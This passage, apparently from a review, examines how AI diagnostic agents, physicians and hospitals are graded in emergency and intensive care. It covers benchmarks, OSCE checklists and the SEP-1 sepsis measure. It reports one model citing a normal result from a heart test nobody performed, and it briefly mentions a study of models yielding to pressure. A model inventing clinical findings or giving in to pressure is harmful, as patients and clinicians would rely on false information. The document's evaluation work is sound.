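*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at when models stop gathering information, using the records of real patients who came to a Boston emergency department with chest pain. In its test, EDBench-CP, the agent starts with the patient's story and vital signs. It then requests examinations and tests one at a time and receives the results from the patient's record. Most requests have a price, and the agent has to name the diagnosis after at most 20 steps.

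The researchers tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 of these cases. In 139 of them the main diagnosis was time-critical, such as a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The models missed between 24% and 45% of these when they received only text. Even the most accurate, Qwen3.8-27B, was right in only about half of all 400 cases. The ten include small models and exclude the leading closed ones, which might do considerably better. Six of them show the range:

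| Model, text only | Median cost of tests | Requests that returned no result | Time-critical diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | $105 | 11% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $374 | 21% | 24.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | $328 | 18% | 39.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | $332 | 40% | 34.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | $420 | 60% | 25.9% |
| Lingshu-32B | $326 | 33% | 45.3% |

Hulu-Med-30A3, a model with extra medical training, is the clearest example of gathering too much information. Asking once for a test that the Boston doctors never ordered may be reasonable, because the agent cannot know what is in the record. But Hulu-Med often asked again after learning that there was no result. In the cases where it ran out of steps, two thirds of its requests were repeat requests for a test that the record did not contain, most often a CT scan of the blood vessels in the chest.

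Gemini's spending in BodyInteract is a milder case. It spent almost twice as much on tests as the physician did, though it chose the early ones well. Meincke and colleagues regularly asked it to estimate the probability of each of four diagnoses. Early in a case, 59% of its steps changed its estimate for the true diagnosis by at least five percentage points. By the sixth and seventh readings of these estimates, only 29% did. Gemini still finished sooner than the physician, so the extra tests added expense but no obvious delay. For a qualified clause, a hospital should count the minutes a test adds before treatment, because the test's price is a poor measure of that delay.

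Qwen3.8-27B had the opposite problem in one case that Wu and colleagues describe. The patient had kidney failure and had missed dialysis. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, came back at 39 times the upper limit. Kidney failure can keep troponin high for months, so the model reasoned that a second, higher reading would point to a heart attack, but it never requested one. It then cited a normal result from another heart test that nobody had done, and diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart. The whole workup cost $93. The same model identified the heart attack when it received the patient's full record at once.

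In the heart attack cases they got wrong, the models had typically seen one troponin result when three were available. This may be partly because the prompt included instructions not to order everything and to prefer the cheapest test that would separate the likely diagnoses. It also included an instruction to rule out the dangerous diagnoses before discharge, but a model that weighs these instructions badly can skip a $45 blood draw and miss a heart attack. Similarly, an agent with a sepsis clause could give too much weight to the wording about delay and skip the culture.

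Stopping early does not explain every failure. In 45% of the cases that a model got wrong, it was also wrong when given the complete record from the start. More tests would probably not have helped in those cases, because the model misread the information it had.

EDBench-CP uses fixed patient records, so a patient cannot get worse while the agent waits, and the agent cannot treat anyone. In 211 of 4,000 text-only runs, a model made a request that the software could not carry out, most often to wait for a repeat measurement, call a consultant or give a treatment. A few of those models may have been trying to treat first and test later, which is sometimes correct, but the benchmark could not record that.

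### How physicians did on the same cases

Wu and colleagues also gave the chest pain cases to four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China. After the researchers removed careless submissions, 307 cases remained, 125 of them with time-critical diagnoses. The physicians missed 42 of those diagnoses (33.6%). Qwen3.8-27B, which in this comparison also saw images of the heart tracings, missed 31 (24.8%), and the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference in overall accuracy was much larger, with the model right in 57.0% of the 307 cases and the physicians in 36.8%.

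The physicians worked at a disadvantage, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B is a better emergency doctor. They read machine-translated records of American patients in software they had never used, and wrote their answers in Chinese, which then had to be translated. They also diagnosed in the brief style of their own hospital, while the correct answers came from long American discharge summaries. Most of the 70 submissions that the researchers removed came from one physician, who had apparently clicked through many cases in under 30 seconds and may not have taken the remaining cases seriously either.

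The four physicians also differed widely, missing between 25.6% and 50.0% of time-critical diagnoses, but each had a different set of cases, so luck accounts for some of the spread. How the model compares depends heavily on which physician it is compared with. One physician missed six of 23 such diagnoses, and Qwen3.8-27B missed ten of the same 23.

The physicians spent a median of $613 per case, almost six times what the model spent. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to habit, since these doctors work in hospitals where scans are cheap and quick. Whether ordering a ten-minute scan is excessive may depend on the hospital.

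### Treating before ruling out harm

In intensive care, models sometimes recommend a treatment without checking whether it is safe for the patient. In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B the records of 94 real intensive care stays, up to a given half hour, and asked what to do next. Senior physicians who had read each patient's entire record, including what happened later, marked which actions would help and which would be dangerous.

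The researchers sorted 394 harmful recommendations by GPT-5.4 and found that most concerned blood pressure drugs, fluids, blood thinners, or ventilation and sedation. They describe a common mistake in which the model recognizes part of a familiar condition and recommends the full set of treatments for it before anyone has ruled out the reasons not to give them.

A 55-year-old woman had bleeding around the brain and dangerously high pressure inside her skull. The usual drugs for this draw water out of the brain by making the blood more concentrated. Her blood was already so concentrated, with a sodium level of 155, that the physicians considered another routine dose dangerous and would have allowed it only as a last resort. The agent recommended one anyway. It had kept a note from earlier in her stay calling for aggressive treatment of pressure spikes, but its summary of recent trends left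 out sodium. Looking up a result already in the chart takes seconds, so the urgency of her condition did not justify skipping the check.

Potentially harmful recommendations were probably much less common than suggested by the headline figure of 47.3%, which Shen and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 with their memory system. That figure cannot be the correct average over these patients, because the rates run from 10% to 18% in the five disease groups with separate results, which make up 82% of the stays. Even if every recommendation for the other patients had been harmful, the average would be only about 30%. In a larger dataset, labeled by Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than by physicians, the rate was 9.0%.

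The same problem affects their argument that models which suggest more right actions also suggest more harmful ones. In the larger dataset, GPT-5.4 was more likely to recommend a helpful action with the memory system than with a simpler method that retrieved old records, and its rate of harmful recommendations was slightly lower (9.0% against 9.6%).

The models in this study wrote lists of recommendations but did not carry them out. A doctor who meant to check the woman's sodium before giving the drug could have written the same list as one who had forgotten the check. The study is therefore better evidence that models leave checks out than that they do them in the wrong order.

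Treating before the test would do much more harm under the stroke clause than under the sepsis clause. If an agent treats suspected sepsis before taking the culture, it loses some information but still gives the patient the right drug. If it treats a suspected stroke before the brain scan, it may give a clot-dissolving drug to someone who is bleeding. An agent that has learned to hurry in sepsis needs to recognize that the scan, unlike the culture, shows whether the treatment is safe.

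## How clinicians and hospitals are graded

Suppose two doctors treat the man with the kidney infection on different nights. Each time the antibiotic is ready at minute 8, but the nurse is too busy to start looking for a vein until then, and the cultures take until minute 20. One doctor gives the antibiotic at minute 8. The other holds it until the cultures are finished. The man is in septic shock, so giving the antibiotic at once is the better choice, but many common grading methods would score the doctor who waited just as high or higher:

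| Method | Antibiotic at minute 8, cultures at minute 20 | Both at minute 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist with the item "draws cultures before antibiotics" | Loses a point | Full marks |
| Global rating | High, if the examiner knows why the order changed | Low, if the examiner notices the wait |
| Critical actions "gives antibiotic" and "obtains cultures" | Pass | Pass |
| Time to antibiotic | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
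| Key-feature question about minute 8 | Correct | Wrong |
| Script concordance question | Depends on a panel of experts | Depends on a panel of experts |

### Checklists and global ratings

Medical schools and licensing bodies often use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of short stations, many with an actor as the patient. Examiners tick items on a checklist, rate the performance as a whole, or do both.

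Suppose a sepsis exam station is marked on 20 equally weighted items, one of which is "draws cultures before antibiotics". A doctor who gives a man in shock antibiotics at minute 8, before drawing cultures, loses 5% of the marks, while one who leaves him untreated for 12 minutes to draw cultures first loses none. Failing to greet the patient would also lose 5%. The examiners could write an exception for shock into the item, but every added condition makes a checklist harder to use, and a long list can overload an examiner who has to watch and write at the same time.

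Experienced doctors may also lose points for skipping steps they don't need. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family doctors, who each interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients. The practicing doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. However, they were not significantly better at making the diagnosis, so their high ratings may partly reflect a confident manner rather than expertise.

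Later results are more favorable to checklists. In one program, internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years took exams with 27 stations in total. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose about equally with training. Only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores.

Researchers who pooled studies of simulated cases also found checklists and global ratings closer than many educators had assumed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between examiners was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80 against 0.69). An examiner can also use the same rating form for many tasks, while each task needs its own checklist. The two scores correlated at 0.76, so either one accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other.

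So the choice of form makes little difference to most candidates' rank, but it can matter a lot for a qualified clause. Two examiners can agree that the doctor gave the antibiotic before taking the cultures, and both wrongly mark the doctor down for it. A global rating avoids this mistake only if the examiner understands the clause. An examiner who learned the old 45-minute limit may see nothing wrong with a 12-minute wait.

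Using both a checklist and a global grade helps to find bad items. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, developed ways to measure when the two scores disagree enough to suggest a problem with the station. If many candidates whom examiners rate as excellent fail to earn the checklist point for drawing cultures first, the exam's writers should probably change the item.

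### Critical actions and time to action

A critical-action list contains only the actions a clinician must take to keep the patient safe, and missing one can mean failing the case. Some exams also require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations, whatever their total score. Grading this way suits sepsis, because a good bedside manner shouldn't make up for failing to give an antibiotic.

But strict scoring makes the wording of each action more important. If "gives antibiotic" and "obtains cultures" are separate actions, both doctors pass, and the examiner learns nothing about their judgment. If "obtains cultures before antibiotics" is a critical action, the doctor who made the better choice fails the station instead of losing 5%.

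The two do differ in time to action, at 8 minutes and 20 minutes. But on that measure alone, a doctor who gave the antibiotic at minute 8 and never took cultures would score equally high. An examiner needs to record the times of both the antibiotic and the cultures, and whether cultures were taken at all.

The times should come from a clock or a video instead of an examiner's impression. In one study, eight raters assessed videos of 22 residents recorded at a two-week emergency course. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters reached only 0.39 on whether actions were timely, 0.30 on whether actions were correct, and 0.49 on overall clinical competence. If a candidate's result depends on whether 12 minutes felt slow to the examiner, a different examiner could easily give a different result.

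### Key-feature problems

Gordon Page and Georges Bordage helped develop key-feature problems for Canada's medical licensing exam. A key feature is a step in a case that is critical to the outcome, usually one where people often go wrong. Candidates answer questions only about those steps. For the sepsis clause, the question could be: "The antibiotic is ready. The nurse needs another 12 minutes for the cultures. What do you do now?" A doctor would get full credit for giving the antibiotic and none for waiting. Candidates can also score zero for selecting too many actions, so they can't gain by choosing everything.

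This method fits a qualified clause best because the examiner can ask about the exact point where the order should change. Its main weakness is that the question points out the conflict, while at the bedside a doctor has to notice, without being told, that the drug is ready and the nurse is still searching for a vein.

As in training, the examiner also needs a second case where the right order is different, such as a stable patient for whom drawing cultures would delay the drug by two minutes. The examiner still can't infer much from two sepsis answers about how the doctor would handle a stroke, so a full exam needs dozens of cases.

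### Script concordance tests

A script concordance test uses cases on which experts disagree. The candidate reads a short case and a plan, then rates how a new piece of information changes the plan's appropriateness, from −2 (much less appropriate) to +2 (much more appropriate). For example, the plan might be to finish the cultures before giving the antibiotic, and the new information might be that this will delay the antibiotic by 12 minutes.

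A panel of experts answers the same question, and each answer earns credit in proportion to the number of panelists who chose it. The most popular answer earns a full point:

| Answer | Panelists out of 15 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor who gives the antibiotic first would probably answer −2 and get a full point from this imaginary panel. If most of the panelists had trained with the 45-minute limit and answered 0, the same doctor would get little or no credit.

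In 2013 Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Bordage argued that educators should stop scoring the tests this way. One objection was that contradictory answers can both earn credit. In the table, a candidate gets some credit whether they think the delay makes the plan worse or better. They also pointed out that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel.

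The most damaging result came from a reanalysis of an earlier test. Someone who chose the midpoint for every question would have scored higher than most of the people who used the scale as intended. Candidates could also raise their scores sharply by never choosing −2 or +2. A doctor who is rightly certain that a man in shock shouldn't wait might therefore score lower than one who always chooses the midpoint.

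Defenders of the test, including Bernard Charlin, who led its development in Montreal, reply that experts disagree about uncertain cases and that a single correct answer would hide this. Test writers can choose questions so that the best answers are spread evenly across the scale, which removes most of the advantage of staying in the middle. That seems a reasonable answer to guessing strategies, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen panel. Script concordance could be useful for questions about a stable patient who might wait ten minutes for cultures, because good doctors differ on such cases. When the patient is in shock, the examiner already knows the right answer and has no reason to give partial credit for a wrong one.

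### Emergency medicine boards

American emergency physicians have encountered several of these methods in their board exams. Through 2025, examiners for the American Board of Emergency Medicine played the patient and staff while the candidate said aloud how they would manage the case. The examiners scored critical actions and rated the quality of the candidate's care. In 2026 the board replaced this oral exam with an in-person one that includes cases on clinical decision-making, prioritization, communication and procedures.

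A prioritization case would be a natural way to test a qualified clause, but the board keeps the scoring keys for its live cases confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a candidate would lose credit for cultures at minute 20. If the key listed the antibiotic and the cultures as separate actions, only the examiner's judgment of the candidate's decisions would distinguish the two doctors.

### How SEP-1 grades hospitals

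Since 2015, American hospitals have reported on their sepsis care through SEP-1, a quality measure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs health insurance for older people. Hospital staff called abstractors read a sample of patient records and answer a long series of questions about each. For patients discharged in early 2018, the *Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures* required a lactate test, an antibiotic and "blood cultures drawn prior to antibiotics" within three hours, and further steps within six.

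A patient's care passes only if it includes every required step. If a hospital completed each of five steps 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, 59% of its cases would pass. The two Nebraska hospitals that Ryder and colleagues studied passed 321 of 628 cases (51.1%) before the shortage of culture bottles. Sixty cases failed the culture step because the culture was drawn after the antibiotic, though within three hours of it. If those cases met every other requirement, accepting their cultures would have raised the pass rate to 61%.

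SEP-1 does make exceptions for late cultures, but they have changed over time. *SEP-1 Specification Manual for January 2017 Discharges* (Townsend, 2016), an email to a mailing list for sepsis staff, explained a new exception for 2017, under which a case could pass if a clinician wrote that waiting for the culture would have delayed the antibiotic by "45 minutes or more". The doctor who avoided a 12-minute delay could not honestly have written that. The 2012 guideline panel had used 45 minutes as the longest acceptable wait, but this exception applied only if the wait would have been at least that long.

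The exception for late 2019 no longer included the number. In that edition of the *Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures*, abstractors could accept a culture drawn after the antibiotic in five situations:

- The patient had received a preventive antibiotic before or after surgery.
- Staff had already started antibiotics in the hospital for an infection.
- The patient had started antibiotics before arriving.
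- An obstetric patient had received preventive antibiotics, for example before a caesarean section.
- A physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant had documented that waiting to start the antibiotic would harm the patient.

The first three applied only to antibiotics started in the 24 hours before staff identified severe sepsis. Only the last covers the choice between speed and cultures. Under it, the care given by the doctor who started the antibiotic at minute 8 passes only if the note explains why.

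Hospitals need to check the edition of the specifications manual that matches a patient's discharge date. The Inpatient VIQR Support Contractor's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025) lists version 5.18 as the edition for 2026. CMS's *National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures updated Specifications Manual* announces version 5.19, with new guidance on SEP-1, for patients discharged from January 2027.

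### Failed attempts and early clocks

Under the 2019 rules, if a nurse tried to draw a blood culture and couldn't find a vein, abstractors recorded the culture as collected at the time of the failed attempt. In the earlier version of the man's case, the first attempt failed at minute 3, before the antibiotic was ready. An abstractor would have entered minute 3 as the collection time, and the cultures would have passed without any note.

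This protects staff from being penalized for a patient's bad veins, but a team that tried once and never got any blood would also have passed. New York's reporting instructions, available from IPRO, a healthcare quality organization, avoid that problem. They use almost the same exceptions but don't let hospitals count failed attempts. In New York, the man's doctor would have needed to write the note.

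The starting time is just as important. The Hospital IQR Program's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), a training webinar for abstractors, discusses a patient whose triage nurse noted at 16:00 that the family suspected a urinary infection. The doctor first recorded a suspected infection at 17:53. The nurse's note counts as documentation of infection, so the clock would start at 16:00 if the patient's other signs already met the criteria. A doctor who gave the antibiotic eight minutes after suspecting an infection would appear to have taken two hours.

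The same webinar shows how much an exception can depend on paperwork. SEP-1 normally calls for 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in patients with low blood pressure or septic shock, but a clinician can order less for a reason such as kidney disease. The smaller volume and the reason must appear in the same note or order. Until version 5.17a of the manual, the clinician who ordered the fluid had to document the reason personally. "Ordering 0 mL due to overload" doesn't qualify, because zero doesn't count as a smaller volume under the rules.

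### The link to payment

Hospitals at first risked losing money only if they failed to report their SEP-1 results. CMS has since added the measure to its Value-Based Purchasing program, starting with payments for fiscal year 2026. The program withholds 2% of hospitals' base Medicare payments for inpatient care and redistributes the money according to their scores. *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026), a notice about training for hospitals, is addressed to participants in both the reporting and purchasing programs.

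SEP-1 is one of many measures in the purchasing score, so one late culture has almost no effect on a hospital's income. The incentive works mainly through managers, who see the pass rate and can easily tell staff to always draw cultures first. That instruction would raise the score even if it delayed treatment for patients in shock.

It can also lead to unnecessary cultures. Two physicians on the Nebraska team reviewed 16 cases that failed because nobody had drawn a blood culture, and judged that a positive result might have changed treatment in only two. Half of the 16 patients had urinary infections, for which a urine culture is usually more informative. Ryder and colleagues want CMS to reconsider the culture requirement, though they acknowledge nobody can know afterward what the missing cultures would have shown.

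### The four-hour target for pneumonia

CMS and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, once graded hospitals on how quickly patients with pneumonia got an antibiotic. The target was originally eight hours from arrival. By 2005 it was four hours, and the public could compare hospitals' results. The same set of measures covered whether emergency departments drew blood cultures before giving the antibiotic.

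The evidence for giving antibiotics within four hours came from hospital records. In 2004 Peter Houck and colleagues reported on 13,771 Medicare patients with pneumonia who hadn't taken antibiotics before arriving. Of those treated within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. The difference remained after adjustment for how ill the patients were, but such adjustment is as uncertain in pneumonia as in sepsis.

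Doctors often cannot tell within four hours whether a patient has pneumonia. An old woman who is short of breath, for example, may have heart failure instead, and her chest X-ray may be unclear. In 2006 Mark Metersky and colleagues had three reviewers examine the records of 86 Medicare patients with pneumonia. In 22% of cases, at least two reviewers found a reason, such as an unclear diagnosis, that could justify a delay in giving antibiotics.

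The measure only counted patients who left the hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. A hospital lost credit if it waited four hours and ten minutes to give one of them antibiotics, but not if it gave antibiotics to ten people with heart failure. So the safest way to score well was to treat anyone who might have pneumonia.

Manreet Kanwar and colleagues found signs of this in 2007, when they compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003, under the eight-hour target, and in 2005, under the four-hour one:

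| Patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic within four hours | 54% | 66% |
| Cultures before the antibiotic | 47% | 70% |
| Pneumonia still the diagnosis at the end of the stay | 76% | 59% |

The hospital got faster and took more cultures first, so it did better on both graded steps. But the share of patients who turned out to have something else rose from about a quarter to about two fifths, and patients received more antibiotics on average. The study covered one hospital in two years, so the target may not have been the only cause. In 2009, Mark Friedberg and colleagues looked at national data on emergency visits for respiratory symptoms and found no sign that public reporting had increased pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use. Some hospitals may have had this harm, but it may have been too rare elsewhere to appear in national figures.

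In 2008, Robert Wachter and colleagues called the target a flawed measure and used it as a warning about publishing scores based on weak evidence. By then the agencies had begun to change it. They extended the limit to six hours and added an exception for cases where a doctor documented an uncertain diagnosis. They dropped the measure for patients discharged from 2012 onward.

### The case for time targets

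Grading speed may still help in some cases, even though the pneumonia target failed. In 2019 Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared more than a million patients in New York and four other states, before and after New York made sepsis protocols mandatory. The share who died in hospital fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjustment, New York's mortality was about three percentage points lower than expected by the end of the study.

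The comparison between New York and other states is some of the best evidence for rules like New York's, because the other states show what might have happened without them. But New York's protocols included fluids, lactate tests and cultures as well as antibiotics, and hospitals knew the state was monitoring them. Any of these could explain the lower mortality.

The evidence on SEP-1 itself is weaker. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues compared matched Medicare patients and found 30-day mortality of 21.8% when care had passed and 27.5% when it had failed. Delay alone can't explain that 5.7-point gap. Even at the California rate for septic shock, every failed case would need a delay of more than three hours, and some cases fail only because the culture was taken shortly after the antibiotic was given. Passing is also easier when the diagnosis is obvious from the start. In 2021 Ian Barbash and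 colleagues and, separately, Chanu Rhee and colleagues reported comparisons of patients before and after SEP-1 began. Both teams found that hospitals did more lactate tests, but neither found a fall in mortality they could attribute to the measure.

Time targets are easiest to defend for septic shock, partly because the diagnosis is usually clearer. Contemporary Pediatrics' *New multisociety position paper details hospital strategies to close gaps* (2026) reports that nine medical societies included giving antibiotics within an hour for septic shock in their top tier of hospital strategies, along with rapid tests on blood cultures. Limiting the target to shock would remove much of the pressure on clinicians to give antibiotics to patients who may only have heart failure or the flu.

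### Grading a qualified clause as pass or fail

When graders turn "cultures first, if this causes no substantial delay" into a yes-or-no question, they usually drop the condition about delay. Some hospitals might respond by delaying antibiotics for patients in shock until cultures are drawn. Many would find better ways to pass, such as drawing blood sooner, but both approaches earn the same grade.

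The right exception can prevent this. The table applies five possible rules to the two doctors from the beginning of the section and to a third, who gives the antibiotic at minute 8 and forgets the cultures:

| Rule for a patient in shock | Antibiotic at 8, cultures at 20 | Both at 20 | Antibiotic at 8, no cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultures before antibiotics, no exceptions | Fail | Pass | Fail |
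| Exception if a note gives a delay of 45 minutes or more | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Exception if a note explains that waiting would cause harm | Pass, with the note | Pass | Fail |
| Cultures may follow within 30 minutes of the antibiotic | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The same, and the antibiotic goes in within five minutes of being ready | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An exception that depends on a note protects only doctors who remember to write one. Staff may also start pasting the same sentence into every record, and then an auditor can't tell whether there was a good reason for the exception. A 30-minute grace period can be checked using only the times of the cultures and the antibiotic, which are usually in the record anyway. Staff must still collect the cultures, but they can give the antibiotic first without having to justify it.

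To identify the doctor who waited, the hospital has to record when the antibiotic was ready as well as apply the grace period. Few quality measures require hospitals to record that time. The limit would need to be longer than five minutes for stable patients, and patients whose diagnosis is still unclear should be exempt until a doctor suspects sepsis. To detect the problem that Kanwar and colleagues found, the hospital should also count patients who received antibiotics but turned out to have no infection.

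Staff could still get around the five-minute limit by leaving the antibiotic in its cabinet until the cultures were nearly finished, so an auditor would also need to check the time from the doctor's order to the dose.

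## How to grade a model's choice

An AI agent's choice is easier to audit than a hospital's because the software can record the minute the antibiotic was ready, and testers can give the agent the same patient 20 times. Existing tests make little use of either advantage. They check whether an agent took the right actions, and sometimes whether it met a deadline, but they don't measure how long one step delayed another.

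### Scores in a simulated emergency department

Yuan and colleagues ran their six-hour shifts in the Clinical Environment Simulator. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposed it to test models in a simulated hospital where each decision changes what happens next. After a shift, a model judge receives an answer key for each patient and a record of what the agent did and when. It scores the diagnosis, the critical actions, timeliness and the choice of where to send the patient, each from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of the four.

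The score for critical actions depends on the fraction of required actions the agent completed. The timeliness score depends on whether the agent completed them before the patient's hidden deadline, and it can be at most 3 if any required actions are missing.

Suppose the answer key for the man with the kidney infection requires an antibiotic, blood cultures, fluids and a lactate test. His antibiotic is ready at minute 8, and he will start to deteriorate at minute 40. Four agents all give the fluids and order the lactate test promptly, but they handle the other two steps differently:

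| Agent | Antibiotic | Cultures | Critical actions | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats first | Minute 8 | Minute 20 | 4 of 4 | Full marks |
| Waits | Minute 20 | Minute 20 | 4 of 4 | Full marks |
| Forgets the cultures | Minute 8 | Never | 3 of 4 | 3 at most |
| Waits too long | Minute 45 | Minute 45 | 4 of 4 | Lower, but the rubric sets no figure |

The judge could reasonably give a 3 for timeliness to both the agent that forgets the cultures and the one that waits until minute 45. The slow agent would then score higher overall because it completed all four actions, even though it made the worse mistake. At the California rate for septic shock, delaying the antibiotic by 37 minutes lowers the man's chance of survival by about 1.1 percentage points. Never taking a culture lowers it by about 0.4 points, under the assumptions used earlier for the break-even delay.

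The agent that treats first and the one that waits until minute 20 get the same score, although only one applied the clause well. Both finish long before minute 40, so the 12-minute wait doesn't affect the score.

Luck also affects the outcome, because the simulator draws each patient's deadline at random within a range. An agent that finishes at minute 45 is on time for a patient whose deadline is minute 50 and late for one whose deadline is minute 40, though it made the same decision for both.

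If the answer key includes cultures, the rule also means that a man who got the right antibiotic at minute 8 could get sicker after the deadline because nobody had drawn blood for them, which is medically odd. To use this simulator for a qualified clause, testers would have to make the man's condition depend on the antibiotic and score the cultures separately.

### Can a model do the grading?

The judge in these tests was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Yuan and colleagues describe a validation by Luo and colleagues in which a blinded rater scored 48 encounters, some managed by physicians and some by agents. The rater's agreement with the judge, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.93 on diagnosis and 0.86 on both critical actions and timeliness. AC2 corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures are high, but one rater and 48 encounters can't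 show how the judge would grade an unusual conflict such as this one.

Yuan and colleagues also had four other models regrade both the original agent and their improved system on all 120 patients. The improved system raised the timeliness score by 0.45 points with GPT-4.1 as judge, and by 0.52 to 0.72 points with the other four. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from a different developer than either the agent or the model that generates the patients' symptoms, so a judge's bias toward related models probably doesn't explain the result.

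However, all five judges used the same rubric and answer key. If the key doesn't mention the order of the two steps, all five can overlook the order and still agree perfectly. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) shows that judges can also share a bias. Four model judges and two independent clinicians decided whether each of 50 answers was appropriate. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the evidence that they were more lenient than the other clinician was weaker. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) also notes that AI scorers have given higher marks than human evaluators in several clinical settings.

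Rewriting the rubric can correct an average bias. In EDBench-CP, the chest pain benchmark, Wu and colleagues had an emergency physician with 12 years of experience score 400 diagnoses from 1 to 5. Their model judge was too strict, so they revised its instructions:

| Judge compared with the physician | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | −0.32 | −0.03 |
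| Same score | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Two or more points apart | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| Diagnoses counted as correct (physician: 58.5%) | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Time-critical diagnoses counted as missed (physician: 29.5%) | 28.1% | 27.3% |

The average difference between the revised judge's scores and the physician's nearly vanished because the judge scored some answers too low and others too high, and these errors canceled out. Large disagreements became more common. The judge did worst in the middle of the scale. Of the 55 diagnoses that the physician scored 3, the judge scored only nine the same, 29 lower and 17 higher.

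The improvement may also be smaller on new cases, because Wu and colleagues measured it on the same 400 diagnoses they had used to revise the rubric. They changed the judge model at the same time, so the new wording may account for only part of the improvement.

For a qualified clause, a case near the middle of the scale is a stable patient whose cultures would delay the antibiotic by 10 or 15 minutes. A model judge would probably grade a 90-minute wait for a patient in shock as wrong, but its verdicts on cases near the middle could be nearly arbitrary.

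Model judges agree with physicians more closely on questions of fact than on questions of judgment. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three model judges rated 95 simulated emergency conversations. The panel agreed with the physicians almost perfectly on whether a model had given in to pressure (0.957 and 0.936, where 1 is perfect). Agreement fell to 0.874 and 0.771 on whether a refusal was appropriate, and the panel approved of more refusals than either physician did.

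A program can answer the question "Did the agent give the antibiotic before the cultures were finished?" from the recorded times. A model judge is useful only for what the log can't show, such as the agent's reasons. The judge's instructions need to stay the same between tests, because *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that even minor changes in wording can make a judge stricter or more lenient.

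### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is probably the best-known medical test that uses rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and for each one physicians wrote a list of what a good answer should or shouldn't contain. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against its list.

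*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments on such criteria. In 22.5% of cases, physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, about as good as the agreement between physicians.

Later comparisons differ on whether models grade as well as physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, scored 0.698 against physicians' judgments, while other physicians scored 0.672. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found the reverse on 52 HealthBench cases, where model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728. In both studies, a model judge does roughly as well as one more physician, but a single physician's opinion is not a very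 firm standard.

The choice of grader also affects the scores. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations and stricter on the general ones. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same grader has scored them. A hospital that tests an agent before and after an update should use the same grader both times.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT and 48.1 without it, compared with 43.7 for answers written by physicians, according to a chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Newer models have come out since. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can apply a qualified clause, because a written answer can recommend both the culture and the antibiotic without anyone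 having to wait for either.

Rubrics can also miss errors that would matter to a patient. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert a single clinical error into each of a set of answers by OpenAI's o3, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors included wrong doses, wrong timing, omitted steps and wrong thresholds for acting. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the altered answers judged that about 80% of the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the answers' scores often stayed the same on the benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench.

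The errors went undetected mainly when no criterion covered the relevant fact. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared correct answers with subtly wrong ones. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

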